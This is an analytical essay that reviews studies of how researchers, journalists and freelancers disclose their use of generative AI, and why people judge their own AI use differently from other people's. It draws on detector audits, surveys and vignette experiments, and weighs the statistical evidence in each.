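A reader of Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) objected that authors who declared nothing might not have used AI. Some surely hadn't, but that makes the trend hard to explain. He and Bu also counted words from a list of 110 that are typical of chatbots. The average paper contained about 15 of them between 2020 and 2022, and more than 30 by 2025. Formulaic writers and non-native speakers were publishing before ChatGPT too, so their presence alone doesn't explain the increase. Some authors may have picked up the vocabulary from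 reading AI text, which would make the estimate too high, but this seems unlikely to account for most of a doubling in three years. Two other word-based methods produced almost the same curve. Their agreement supports the upward trend more than the exact level, because all three methods depend on word choice.

The count of disclosures is less certain than the ratio suggests. He and Bu's full-text sample includes 4,513 papers from 2025, and the 0.43% that disclosed AI use comes to 19 papers. With so few, chance alone could put the ratio anywhere between roughly 25 to 1 and 70 to 1. The search also covered only disclosures printed in the paper, mainly in the methods and acknowledgements. A few journals ask for disclosure in a cover letter or the submission system instead, and an author who told the editor there would be counted as not disclosing.

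*Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) examined 25,114 manuscripts sent to 49 medical journals between April and November 2024. The publisher required authors to disclose any use of AI, and they did so for 5.7% of manuscripts. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, found a lower rate at 13 JAMA Network journals, which also asked authors directly about AI use. Authors declared it for 2.7% of the 82,829 manuscripts submitted between September 2023 and May 2025, and the monthly rate rose from 1.6% to 4.2%.

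AlFayyad and colleagues compared their 5.7% disclosure rate with earlier surveys in which 28% to 76% of researchers said they used AI. If 28% used it, about one user in five disclosed it, and if 76% did, about one in 13. The team did not run a detector, and the comparison probably exaggerates concealment because a researcher who uses AI to look for articles may have written the manuscript in question without it. AlFayyad and colleagues report that 87% of authors who disclosed AI use had used it to improve their writing.

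The American Association for Cancer Research did use a detector, a commercial product called Pangram that scores how likely it is that AI wrote a text. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, ran it on manuscripts submitted to the association's ten journals. It flagged 23% of the abstracts from 2024 and 10% of the methods sections. To measure false alarms, they also ran it on 18,467 abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, and it flagged 40 (0.22%). At that rate, about 1% of the flags on 2024 abstracts would be wrong. Like the word-frequency method, the detector could not distinguish text that AI wrote from text that AI translated or edited. Authors at institutions outside English-speaking countries were more than twice as likely as those within them to have AI text in their manuscripts, and many may have wanted help with their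 English.

Price (2025), in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*, quotes a report in Nature that less than 25% of the cancer journals' authors disclosed their use of AI, although the publisher required it. If that figure refers to authors whose text the detector flagged, it is about ten times the rate that He and Bu's ratio implies. Cancer researchers may be more candid than other scientists, but part of the difference is probably that the publisher asked authors at submission, while He and Bu could find only disclosures that appeared in published papers.

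### Mathematicians and computer scientists

More recent counts in two other fields found far more disclosure. Hendrik De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, opened every new preprint in classical analysis and representation theory from 14 to 18 September 2026. *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) reports that 67 of the 152 papers had a statement about AI. Six said no AI was used, eight mentioned it only for language, typesetting or figures, and 53 reported using it for the mathematics itself. So 61 papers, or 40%, disclosed some use.

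De Bie used no detector, so the number of papers that involved AI is unknown. It was at least 61, the number that disclosed AI use, and at most 146, if all 85 papers without a statement also involved AI. The disclosure rate among papers that involved AI was therefore between 42% and 100%. Even 42% is far above the one in 40 that He and Bu found. However, De Bie covered only classical analysis and representation theory, which are a small part of science, and counted about 18 months after the last quarter He and Bu studied.

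De Bie then emailed every paper's authors and asked those without a statement to add one. By the time of the article, De Bie had received 33 replies. Several authors promised to include a statement in their first revision, which suggests that at least some of the omissions were oversights. Others were willing to disclose AI use but refused to name the model.

*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found statements disclosing AI use in 64% of the 19,525 papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), and in 40% of the 3,216 papers accepted at the 2025 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP). ICLR encouraged authors to put the statement in a separate section of the paper. EMNLP also accepted an answer on a submission checklist, and the 40% includes those answers. Mohapatra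 and Pruthi used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to find the statements, and its results exactly matched those of human readers on a test of 100 papers.

A statement about AI use does not guarantee that readers learn what the AI did. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions. It says that a language model polished the writing and had no part in the ideas or experiments. The researchers ruled out shared authors as the reason for the repetition, and Pangram classified the statement as AI-generated. The statement may well be true of many of the 95 papers, but their authors evidently didn't write it to describe their own work.

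Mohapatra and Pruthi also asked 109 computer scientists how necessary disclosure is for 21 research tasks, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Generating synthetic data averaged 4.02 and proposing new hypotheses 3.54, while editing a paper for readability was among the lowest. Yet 96.5% of the ICLR disclosure statements mentioned editing, and 2.1% mentioned synthetic data. This is what one would expect if authors admitted the harmless uses and hid the serious ones, but it doesn't show that they do, because many more people presumably use AI for editing than for making data. A detector of AI prose couldn't settle the question, since people can use AI to generate data or hypotheses without leaving any AI-written sentences in the paper.

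### Newspapers

The newspaper audit by Russell and colleagues covered 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% of them AI-generated and another 3.9% a mixture of human and AI writing, for a total of 9.1%. The researchers then checked 200 of the flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, for any disclosure of AI use and found it in seven (3.5%).

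Two of the researchers work for Pangram, so the detector's accuracy needs other support. Pangram reports that its detector wrongly flags about 0.001% of human news articles, and Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas separately measured a false-positive rate of 0.08%. Russell and colleagues also ran the detector on 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT. It flagged five, or 0.10%.

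A false-positive rate matters more where real AI use is rare. Pangram flagged 9.1% of the whole sample, so a false-positive rate of 0.10% would make only about one flag in 90 wrong. At the New York Times, Washington Post and Wall Street Journal, it flagged 0.71% of news articles, and the same rate would make about one flag in seven wrong. Each wrong flag would make a journalist with nothing to disclose seem to be hiding AI use.

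Russell and colleagues also compared Pangram with a competing detector, GPTZero, on 1,000 articles. GPTZero gave the same result for 98.4% of the articles that Pangram labeled human, but for only 78.4% of those it labeled AI-generated. The researchers think most of the disagreement comes from how the two products treat mixed text. Even if GPTZero were always right, about 157 of the 200 audited articles would still contain AI text, and the seven disclosures would amount to 4.5% of them, so detector error is unlikely to change the finding that newspapers rarely disclose AI use.

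It is less clear what the journalists failed to disclose. In a mixed article, AI may have drafted half the text or smoothed a few paragraphs. Some reporters may not know that their article contains AI text. Russell and colleagues cite a Calexico Chronicle story that Pangram rated as human-written, except for a quotation that a source had apparently produced with AI. The audit also took one article per newspaper, so it gave little weight to publishers that use AI heavily and say so. Advance Publications, for instance, discloses AI use in its weather reports, 81% of which Pangram flagged.

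### Why the rates cannot be ranked

| Count | Work | Share with a disclosure | Estimate of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | 75,172 published papers, 2023 to mid-2025 | 0.1% | Word frequencies in groups of abstracts |
| Perlis and colleagues | 82,829 submissions, September 2023 to May 2025 | 2.7% | None |
| AlFayyad and colleagues | 25,114 submissions, April to November 2024 | 5.7% | Surveys of researchers |
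| Russell and colleagues | 200 articles that a detector had flagged, summer 2025 | 3.5% | Pangram |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi, EMNLP | 3,216 accepted papers, 2025 | 40% | None |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi, ICLR | 19,525 submissions, 2026 | 64% | None |
| De Bie | 152 preprints, September 2026 | 40% | None |

The newspapers' 3.5% disclosure rate isn't directly comparable to the scientists' 0.1%, because it is a percentage of articles that probably involved AI, while the 0.1% is a percentage of all papers. Calculated the same way as the newspapers' figure, He and Bu's ratio for early 2025 is about 2.5%. This suggests that newspapers and journals disclosed AI use at similar rates, though the methods are too different for a precise comparison.

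The rates also reflect both changes over time and differences between fields. AI use and disclosure have both grown quickly, so a 2026 count should be higher than a 2024 count even if authors are no more honest. Computer scientists and mathematicians may have become used to discussing AI sooner than cancer researchers or local reporters. No one has applied a single method to all these groups in the same month.

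These researchers counted documents, and most scientific papers have several authors. One co-author may have used a chatbot without telling the others, including whoever filled in the journal's form. The counts also don't show whether authors who didn't disclose their AI use expect other people to disclose theirs, so even a disclosure rate of zero would not establish a double standard.

### Authors who do not know what to disclose

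An Oxford University Press survey of more than 2,600 researchers around the world found that 74% were unclear about what AI use they should disclose, and that only 36% kept records of their AI use during research. The publisher released the survey in September along with new guidelines, and *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (Heaton, 2026) summarises the results.

Research Agenda's *AI and the research system* (2026) describes the 74% differently, as researchers who felt there was a "general lack of clarity" about disclosure. A researcher can find the rules unclear in general and still know what their own journal requires, so the share who are personally confused may be lower. The 36% who kept records is a share of all respondents, including those who never use AI and so have nothing to record. These non-users made up 15% of respondents in science, technology and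 medicine, 18% in the social sciences and 35% in the arts and humanities. If a fifth of the sample never used AI, at most 45% of the users kept records.

Researchers may fail to disclose AI use without intending to deceive, because they kept no record of it. A biologist might ask a chatbot to summarise some articles in January, fix a script in May and shorten the abstract in November. The biologist then has to state on a submission form which tools the authors used and for what. Without notes, the biologist would have to guess and could easily leave something out.

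Many authors aren't asked whether they used AI. Among 1,119 researchers who had published a journal article in the previous 12 months, 42% said the journal had asked, 40% said it had not and 18% weren't sure. Research Agenda reports that 52% of recent book authors and 61% of grant applicants had not been asked. Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026) says that nearly half of journal authors do not acknowledge the extent of their AI use, but some of them must have been writing for journals that didn't ask.

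The word "AI" is itself confusing. Another reader of Times Higher Education's February article had used voice-recognition software for years because of a disability, and pointed out that both this and spellcheckers are forms of AI. The reader didn't use chatbots and would have resented having to declare the software alongside them. Someone in that position could honestly answer either yes or no when a form asks about AI use.

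Unclear rules can't fully explain the low disclosure rates. The BMJ and JAMA journals required every author to answer a question about AI use, and their disclosure rates were still in single digits when a detector flagged 23% of abstracts at the cancer journals. Some authors must have known that they had used AI and left it out. But even authors who are asked directly have to decide whether having a chatbot correct their English counts as using AI to prepare a manuscript. The computer scientists in Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey rated such editing as rarely worth disclosing, but detectors still flag it.

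One respondent told Oxford University Press that they usually made sure nobody could detect their AI use, because they didn't know what they were supposed to disclose.

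## Why people judge their own AI use differently from other people's

Use.AI's totals are possible even if nobody holds a double standard. An experiment can test whether people do. Researchers can describe the same piece of work to two randomly chosen groups, telling one group that they wrote it and the other that they are reading it. The groups are alike on average, so if their views on disclosure differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from their roles.

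Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, ran such an experiment with 727 American adults in August 2025. Each participant read one vignette, a short invented situation with randomly varied details, and took the role of either the reader or the writer of a text. The text was a school applicant's personal statement, a job applicant's cover letter, a software tutorial, an article on American history, a science fiction story or a travel blog post. Every vignette made clear that no rule explicitly forbade AI. Participants then answered yes or no to whether disclosure was necessary, and explained why.

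The vignettes also described how the writer had used AI, which Fang and colleagues varied in four ways. The writer either had a concrete plan and steered the AI towards it, or had no plan and let the AI lead. The AI's text either went into the final piece with few changes or served only as a reference. The writer either could or could not have produced something similar without AI, and had put in either a lot of time and effort or much less.

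Readers called disclosure necessary more often than writers did. In the paper's main estimate, writers had 79.7% lower odds of calling it necessary. Odds are the share who say yes divided by the share who say no, so if 80% of readers said yes, their odds would be 4 to 1. Cutting those odds by 79.7% leaves 0.81 to 1, or about 45% of writers saying yes.

The 79.7% estimate applies only to vignettes at the low setting of all four features, including a writer who had no plan and put in little effort, because the statistical model lets each feature affect readers and writers differently. Averaging the published coefficients over all the versions gives a much smaller but still large gap, with writers' odds a little under half of readers'.

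The next table, calculated from the same coefficients, shows how each feature multiplies the odds of a yes. A figure of 2 would double the odds and 0.5 would halve them.

| Feature of the case | Readers | Writers |
|---|---|---|
| The writer had a plan and steered the AI | 0.29 | 1.36 |
| The AI's text went in with few changes | 2.56 | 2.27 |
| The writer could have managed without AI | 0.47 | 0.73 |
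| The writer put in a lot of time and effort | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Readers and writers largely agree about AI text that is used unchanged, which more than doubles the odds that either will call for disclosure. Effort hardly matters to either group, although Fang and colleagues had expected it to, because people tend to value work more when they think it took more effort. The purpose of the text made no clear difference either, so participants were about as strict about a travel blog as about a job application.

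The figures for whether the writer could have managed without AI may be reversed. Fang and colleagues define "high replaceability" as the writer being able to do comparable work alone, but their appendix of vignette texts puts that wording under "low". If the appendix shows what participants read, people wanted disclosure more when the writer could have done without AI, which would be a strange result. A labelling mistake in the appendix seems more likely.

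### When the AI takes the lead

Steering is the only feature on which the two roles clearly diverged. Suppose again that 80% of readers want disclosure when the writer had no plan and let the AI lead. With the other three features at their low settings, the coefficients then give these percentages for the remaining cases:

| Share calling disclosure necessary | The AI led | The writer steered |
|---|---|---|
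| Readers | 80% | 54% |
| Writers | 45% | 53% |

Readers want disclosure most when the writer did little to direct the AI, but writers see less need for it in that situation. The gap between the two groups is 35 points there and almost nothing when the writer directs the AI.

A recruiter reads a cover letter partly to learn what the applicant thinks is worth mentioning. If the AI chose the points, the recruiter learns less about the applicant and can't tell this from the page.

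The writers' side is harder to explain. Disclosure may feel like owning up to a decision. Someone who plans an article and has a chatbot carry out the plan knows that they decided to use AI, while someone who accepts whatever their software proposes may not feel that they decided anything. Fang and colleagues suggest something similar about the gap as a whole, that writers can stop noticing AI as a contributor when it is built into their writing software. Embarrassment seems a weaker explanation. Admitting that the AI led is worse than admitting that it followed instructions, but it would be embarrassing to admit to pasting in the AI's text too, and writers saw more need for disclosure in that case.

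The experiment gives strong evidence that steering matters more to readers than to writers, but only weak evidence that writers respond to it in the opposite way. The coefficient for the writers' reversal is 0.31, with a standard error of about 0.28 implied by the published standard errors. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.24 to 0.86, which includes zero, so there may be no reversal to explain.

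### What a study with one role per person can prove

Each participant judged as either a reader or a writer, so no individual in the study contradicted themselves. But random assignment makes the result more informative than Use.AI's totals, because the percentages for readers and writers are estimates for the same population. In the invented example, 80% of readers call disclosure necessary when the AI leads, and 55% of writers call it unnecessary. These add up to 135%, so by the Fréchet formula at least 35% of people would call disclosure necessary as readers and unnecessary as writers. For Use.AI's totals, the same formula gave a minimum of zero.

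This shows that some people's standard depends on their role, even for an identical case, but not that they hold two standards at once. A participant who answered as a reader and then as a writer might notice the inconsistency and change one of the answers. Whether to call the gap a "double standard" depends on what such people would do after noticing it, and an experiment that gives each person only one role can't test that.

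Participants also only imagined the situation. Fang and colleagues argue that the gap they found is a conservative estimate, because social desirability bias would push writers, who want to look honest, towards answering yes. That argument is reasonable but incomplete, because readers can also lean towards yes, and answering yes requires nothing of them.

### Freelancers and their clients

In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap among people with money at stake. They interviewed 41 freelancers from platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr, surveyed another 100, and put matching questions to 145 clients who hire through such platforms. Of the clients, 25.9% expected freelancers to disclose AI use unprompted, but only 8.6% of the freelancers said they would.

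Most people on both sides therefore agreed that freelancers need not volunteer the information. Hwang and colleagues report that 53.8% of workers and 40.7% of clients thought disclosure unnecessary, but the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Workers chose "No, I would not disclose at all", while clients chose "No, I don't mind whether they disclose", and these answers are compatible. In the interviews, only three of the 41 freelancers said they would never disclose, while the largest group, 16 people, said they would if the client asked. Freelancers may have found it harder to tell a researcher on a video call that they would never disclose than to select that answer in a questionnaire.

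Most of the interviewees kept quiet because they thought their AI use was unnecessary or awkward to mention, like telling a boss which email program they use, not because they feared how clients would react. Many also believed clients already knew. In the survey, 63.5% of workers thought clients could recognise AI use most of the time just by looking at the work. One freelancer who also teaches could tell when students used AI, assumed clients could do the same, and took a client's silence as a "silent 'yes'".

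Clients were much less sure, rating their ability to spot AI use at 3.11 on a five-point scale, where 3 meant about half the time. The platforms gave them no detection tools. Even that rating may be too high. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) showed 647 people emails set in invented personal and professional situations. They told some participants that the sender had written the email, some that AI had generated it, some that either was possible, and some nothing.

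Someone who is unsure whether a sender wrote a message or used AI should form an impression between the ones they would form if they knew either to be true. Zhu and Molnar write this as *I*<sub>U</sub> = *p*<sub>H</sub>*I*<sub>H</sub> + *p*<sub>AI</sub>*I*<sub>AI</sub>, where *I*<sub>H</sub> and *I*<sub>AI</sub> are the impressions of a sender known to have written the message or to have used AI, and *p*<sub>H</sub> and *p*<sub>AI</sub> are the probabilities of each. If a human-written email earned its sender 80 points and an AI-generated one 40, a reader who thought the two equally likely should give 60. But participants who were told nothing about AI rated the sender almost exactly as highly as those who knew that a person had written the email, although 46% of the sample had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks.

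PsyPost's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages* reports that a later experiment gave the same result, and that heavy users of AI were no more likely than other people to suspect others of using it. A client paying for a report presumably reads more critically than a volunteer reading an invented email, but a freelancer who treats a client's silence as informed consent is probably often wrong.

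Workers and clients also disagreed about what counts as a minor use of AI. Clients always classed generating ideas as major, while many workers thought it minor if the AI only helped with early brainstorming or final touches. Workers considered drafting emails minor, but clients thought it major if the email was going to a customer. A worker and a client could therefore agree that only major uses need disclosure and still disagree about whether a particular job involved one.

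### What happened when workers saw the rules

Hwang and colleagues then collected the clients' written AI policies, asking clients who had none to write one, and showed the policies to 100 more freelancers. Each freelancer read one policy from each of five categories, ranging from a ban on AI to full automation, and said what they thought each policy required and what they would do.

When a policy allowed AI for minor or major tasks, most clients thought disclosure was unnecessary, but about half of the workers believed they had to disclose their AI use without being asked. This reverses the gap in the earlier surveys, because here the people doing the work saw more need for disclosure than the people receiving it. When a policy banned AI, clients wanted workers who broke the rule to say so, but workers often saw the ban as a reason to keep quiet, because disclosure would only confirm that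 they had broken it.

Workers' plans didn't differ significantly from how they interpreted the rules, so they at least said they would comply. But the rules were hard to interpret. Some clients who intended "no AI use" still allowed it for drafting or administrative tasks, and others asked workers to use AI "with common sense". Freelancers who had dealt with explicit policies before were better at interpreting new ones.

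This experiment is some of the best evidence that freelancers don't stay silent simply because they want to hide their AI use. They read an extra duty into permissive policies, which people looking for an excuse would be unlikely to do. The results for bans reflect less well on them, because they were least willing to disclose under bans, even though that was when clients most wanted to know.

### Studies from before and after ChatGPT

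Psychologists were looking for differences of this kind before most people had used a chatbot. For *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations*, Purcell, Dong and colleagues (2023) surveyed 477 people in Britain and 765 in the United States about tools that alter someone's writing, voice or appearance on video. The surveys took place in 2021 and 2022, according to *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026), which covered the work when the British Journal of Psychology published it.

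In the American study, people rated their own likelihood of using such tools at 40 out of 100 and other people's at 71. As with the Chicago students, both averages can't be right if respondents and "others" are the same population. But the acceptability ratings went the opposite way from the headlines about Use.AI, with people slightly stricter about their own use. Participants who considered their own use rated its acceptability at 53 out of 100, and those who considered other people's use rated it at 58.

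Purcell and colleagues also concluded that people expect others to use the tools irresponsibly. When participants judged themselves, the uses they expected to make closely matched the uses they found acceptable, with a slope of 0.78. The slope was only 0.34 when they judged others. "Irresponsibly" is a strong word for this, because people act on their own view of what is acceptable, and anyone who knows that opinions vary should expect a weaker match between their own view and other people's conduct.

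The British study shows how much the format of a question matters. Each participant rated both open and secret use of the tools, and secret use scored clearly lower, at 2.72 against 3.41 out of 5. In the American study, each participant saw only one version, and the difference was only about three points out of 100 and not statistically significant. People may care about secrecy mainly when a question draws their attention to it, as Use.AI's presumably did.

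*Acceptability lies in the eye of the beholder* (Celiktutan, Klesse and Tuk, 2024) reports nine studies with 4,498 participants. Half of the participants made something with ChatGPT, or imagined doing so, and half thought about someone else doing the same task, according to a summary from the researchers' business school (RSM, 2024). The tasks included job applications, student assignments and brainstorming. People credited themselves with about 54% of the result but another person with only about 38%. They thought they used ChatGPT mainly for inspiration while others used it to outsource the work, and they found their own use more acceptable.

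Celiktutan and colleagues found the reverse of what Purcell and colleagues had found about acceptability. The difference in tools may explain some of this, because software that changes a person's face on a video call is stranger than a chatbot that helps with an essay. Timing probably matters too, because by 2024 many people regularly used such tools and had that use to justify, whereas in 2021 few had used them and people on average didn't expect to.

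The 16-point gap between 54% and 38% shows that at least one group was wrong on average, but not which one. Tuk thinks people overestimate their own contribution. The Epoch AI survey supports this, since workers used most AI outputs almost unchanged, which sounds more like outsourcing than inspiration. However, those workers were describing single outputs, and a person can paste in several and still do most of a project.

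*Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) tested how people treat AI users when they can act on their disapproval. Participants destroyed on average 36% of the earnings of people who had relied entirely on AI for a task. Regular users of AI punished less harshly than non-users, whereas one would expect similar punishment from both groups if users excused themselves while condemning everyone else. But regular users still punished, and the study compared groups, not how each person judged themselves and others.

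In interviews, one person can express both views. *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) is an interview study of shame and AI use among computing students. One student admitted to silently judging classmates who used ChatGPT, and for that reason would not want to use it in front of strangers. In *It's OK Because* (2026), a study of how students justify using AI for academic writing, one participant kept using it despite a strict ban and their own moral objections, and said the ban was only "creating moral conflict". Another was uncomfortable disclosing the full extent of their use, even though the instructor allowed AI if students disclosed their prompts. These interviews show how different the reasons for hiding AI use can be, but they are too few to show how common such people are.

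### Three explanations

Fang and colleagues suggest that the gap they found may come from self-serving bias, the tendency to credit good results to one's own ability. This would lead writers to underestimate what the AI did. If so, the gap should remain when both sides have the same facts, and people should claim more than their true share of the work. The vignettes gave both roles the same facts, and a gap remained. The 54% and 38% in the Rotterdam studies also fit. But a bias towards excusing oneself should make writers more lenient in every case. It doesn't explain why they agreed with readers that writers should disclose pasted text, why the gap almost disappeared when the writer steered the AI, or, least of all, why freelancers with a permissive policy were stricter than their clients.

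A kinder explanation is that writers know how they used AI and readers don't. I know that the chatbot only fixed my commas, but it might have written your whole report, so I ask you to tell me. If so, the gap should close once readers learn what the writer did. In the vignettes it closed only for writers who steered the AI, so a lack of information can't be the whole reason. The test is imperfect because the vignettes had already told respondents what a disclosure would, and some may have answered on behalf of an ordinary reader who wouldn't know. Information does help to explain the freelancers' behaviour, since many stayed silent partly because they thought the client could tell they had used AI. If that is their reason, they should disclose more after learning how poorly people recognise AI's work, and a cheap experiment could test this.

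Readers and writers also want different things. Disclosure gives readers useful information at no risk to them, while writers risk losing trust or credit. If this explains the gap in their judgments, the gap should grow when writers have more to lose and close when disclosure is safe. The policy experiment fits this well, since workers were more willing to disclose when the client welcomed AI and less willing when an admission would prove misconduct. One freelancer explained staying silent by saying that "the pros of using it (AI) just outweigh the cons so much".

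The vignettes are a weaker test of this explanation. A personal statement for a school has higher stakes than a travel blog, but purpose made no clear difference. However, Fang and colleagues' main model estimated the effect of purpose for readers and writers together. A job application could make readers stricter and writers more lenient, which would cancel out in the combined estimate.

These explanations are compatible, and each seems to account for something different. Interests best explain when freelancers are willing to speak up. Self-serving judgement is the most likely reason people think their own share of the work is so large. Poor information explains some honest mistakes, such as treating a client's silence as consent. *Social Judgments of Generative AI Users*, a 2026 review, likewise distinguishes how people see their own AI use from how observers see it, using attribution theory,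 the study of how people explain behaviour.

### When the difference is defensible

A double standard means judging similar cases differently. The Rotterdam results suggest that people may honestly misjudge which cases are similar, seeing their own AI use as a grammar check and everyone else's as an AI-written market analysis. People who make this mistake in good faith aren't hypocrites, but they have good reason to check whether their own use really is different, because the mistake always favors them.

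Readers can't see how a writer worked, so they have good reason to ask for disclosure. That difference in information doesn't justify the writer's silence, because if only the writer knows that AI wrote the analysis, nobody else can tell the client. A freelancer who truly believes the client already knows AI wrote it isn't trying to deceive anyone. But the freelancer could simply ask, and one who avoids asking because the answer might be no can't use ignorance as an excuse.

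A person can openly want disclosure when reading and privacy when writing without being a hypocrite, just as people want low prices when they buy and high prices when they sell. But someone who says that other people *should* disclose is saying they have a duty to, which is more than a preference, and that person then has the same duty to their own readers in similar cases.

People who favour a rule but don't want to be the only one following it are an exception. A freelancer may sincerely think that everyone should disclose AI use, yet expect to lose work to silent competitors by going first. Similarly, someone can favour higher taxes without sending the treasury a voluntary payment. The exception depends on whether they would follow a rule that bound everyone. Many freelancers say they would, and one told Hwang and colleagues, "I would certainly follow the rules if there were any." The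 exception doesn't cover the workers who planned to hide that they had broken a ban, because they already had a rule.

The student who broke the ban and felt bad about it showed weakness rather than hypocrisy, because they applied the same standard to themselves as to others and failed to meet it. A hypocrite thinks the same failure is fine in their own case and wrong in other people's, with no better reason than that it suits them.

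## When people regard AI-made work as their own

People who believe a piece of work is theirs may think they have nothing to disclose. Most of Use.AI's respondents would regard AI-made work as their own if they had instructed the AI and approved the result (69%), taken responsibility for accuracy (71%) or revised the text (74%).

These conditions require different amounts of effort. Someone can type an instruction and approve the result in a minute, while revising a long report can take all afternoon. Taking responsibility for accuracy could mean checking every figure or only being willing to take the blame. Yet agreement varies by only five percentage points. If everyone who accepted the first condition also accepted revision, revising made the difference for 5 respondents in 100.

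Perhaps most people think giving instructions is enough to make the work their own. But "revised" may also have meant little to respondents, since it covers anything from moving a comma to rewriting every page. And if the three statements appeared one after another, many people may have repeated their first answer. Based on the totals, the share of the sample that agreed with all three could be anywhere from 14% (69 + 74 + 71 − 200) to 69%.

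The totals also show that people who claim AI-made work as their own don't always stay silent about AI. If the same people answered both questions, and the 54% who did not choose silence would all disclose AI's role, then at least 23% of the sample (69 + 54 − 100) would both claim the work and disclose. That is a third of the 69% who claimed ownership on the easiest terms.

Cawley quotes Herasymov as telling the press that "AI is separating the production of work from the ownership of it". That is probably right, but "ownership" can mean several things, and the press accounts don't show which one respondents had in mind.

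### Four meanings of "my own work"

Suppose an analyst uses a two-line prompt to have a chatbot write an eight-page report on whether the company should open a second warehouse. The analyst rewrites the opening paragraph, corrects a supplier's name, puts their own name on the report and sends it to the board.

If "own work" means work the analyst made, the report mostly doesn't qualify, because the chatbot chose the arguments, their order and nearly all the words. The analyst may not notice how much it decided. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) describes research by Kim and colleagues suggesting that AI has little influence on a project's overall direction but more on its smaller decisions, which users don't always recognise. The analyst, who will remember choosing the question, may never realise that the chatbot chose which costs to count.

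The analyst may still feel that the report is their own, but two people who did exactly the same thing could feel differently.

The analyst has to answer for the report. If the company signs a lease because of a rent figure the chatbot invented, the board will still hold the analyst responsible. But people often answer for work they didn't make, as a newspaper editor does for a reporter's article. The 71% who thought responsibility was enough for authorship were mistaking a consequence of signing the work for a reason to call the signer its author.

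Medical journals use a stricter test, summarised in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023). An author must have contributed substantially to the idea or the data, drafted or critically revised the text, approved the final version and accepted responsibility for all of it. Use.AI's three conditions resemble parts of this test, but the journals require every part. The analyst approved the report and has to answer for it, but correcting a name and rewriting one paragraph is hardly a critical revision.

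In the United States, copyright would cover little more than the analyst's opening paragraph, and the employer would normally own that copyright because the analyst wrote the paragraph as part of their job.

### The AI ghostwriter effect

Draxler and colleagues tested whether people who feel that a text isn't theirs will say who wrote it. In July 2022, before ChatGPT existed, they asked 30 people to each produce four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York and publish them on a website. Participants wrote one postcard themselves and used GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, for the other three. They could change up to 30 words of one, chose another from a set of three, and had to accept the last one as it was.

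After publishing all four postcards, participants marked on a scale whether each text should belong to them or to the AI. They claimed the one they had written and tended to assign the other three to the AI. Being able to change 30 words made no statistically significant difference compared with simply receiving a text, although 30 words is a fairly generous allowance for light editing in a postcard of 100 to 200 words. The result resembles the small gap between Use.AI's 69% and 74%, except that here most people felt a lightly edited text was not theirs. With only 30 participants, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

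Before that, participants had filled in a blank author field to publish each postcard. For each kind of AI postcard, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned AI there. Most of the others put their own names on texts that they later said should belong to the AI. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI ghostwriter effect. The few who mentioned AI seem to have thought about how much they had contributed. All of them listed the AI alongside a person on the postcards they had edited, while six of seven named the AI alone on those they had to accept unchanged.

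In a second study, in December 2022, people named the AI much more often. The 96 participants received finished postcards, each attributed to either an AI or a human ghostwriter called Sasha, though GPT-3 had written them all. This time they chose the author from a menu that included the AI, Sasha and themselves. Seventy-one of them (74%) named the AI, up from 23% for the comparable postcards in the first study.

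The menu is the most obvious reason for the increase. Someone filling in an empty field labelled "author" may think only of people, whereas a list that includes "AI" reminds them of the software and makes crediting it look acceptable. But other things changed too. About half of the second group had already chosen an author for the human ghostwriter's text before they came to the AI's, which could have made them think harder about who deserved credit. ChatGPT had also come out at the end of November, shortly before the second study. The two studies therefore can't show how much of the increase the menu caused. Still, since people credited the AI so much more often under slightly different conditions, failing to credit it is unlikely to be mainly a deliberate attempt to deceive.

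Participants named Sasha more often than the AI, by 79 to 71. Draxler and colleagues report this difference as highly significant, with a test statistic of 31.92. But they used McNemar's test, which counts only the people who treated the two ghostwriters differently, and a gap of eight people can't produce a statistic above 8. Based on the published counts, the difference may be due to chance. The study is better evidence that people often leave out human ghostwriters too.

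People who felt that a text belonged to the AI were only slightly more likely to name it, with a correlation of 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation for Sasha was nearly the same. Of the 96 participants, 59 said it should be compulsory to mark texts written with AI's help. Since 71 named the AI, at least 12 must have done so without thinking it should be compulsory.

Nobody's job depended on the postcards, and nobody had actually been to New York. Draxler and colleagues think these low stakes made participants more willing to name the AI than they would be in real life. The low stakes could also have made them careless about a field that had no consequences. The finding that has held up best is the weak link between whose text people feel it is and whose name they put on it, because later research on more serious work has found something similar.

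### Control, understanding and pride

In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (2025), Jessica He, Stephanie Houde and Justin Weisz asked office workers how much credit a partner deserved for contributions to a piece of writing. The answers depended on the kind of contribution, its size and who took the initiative. Workers also gave an AI less credit than a human partner for an equivalent contribution. The analyst would probably have felt obliged to name a colleague who had drafted the warehouse report, but may feel that they produced the same eight pages themselves with a chatbot as a tool.

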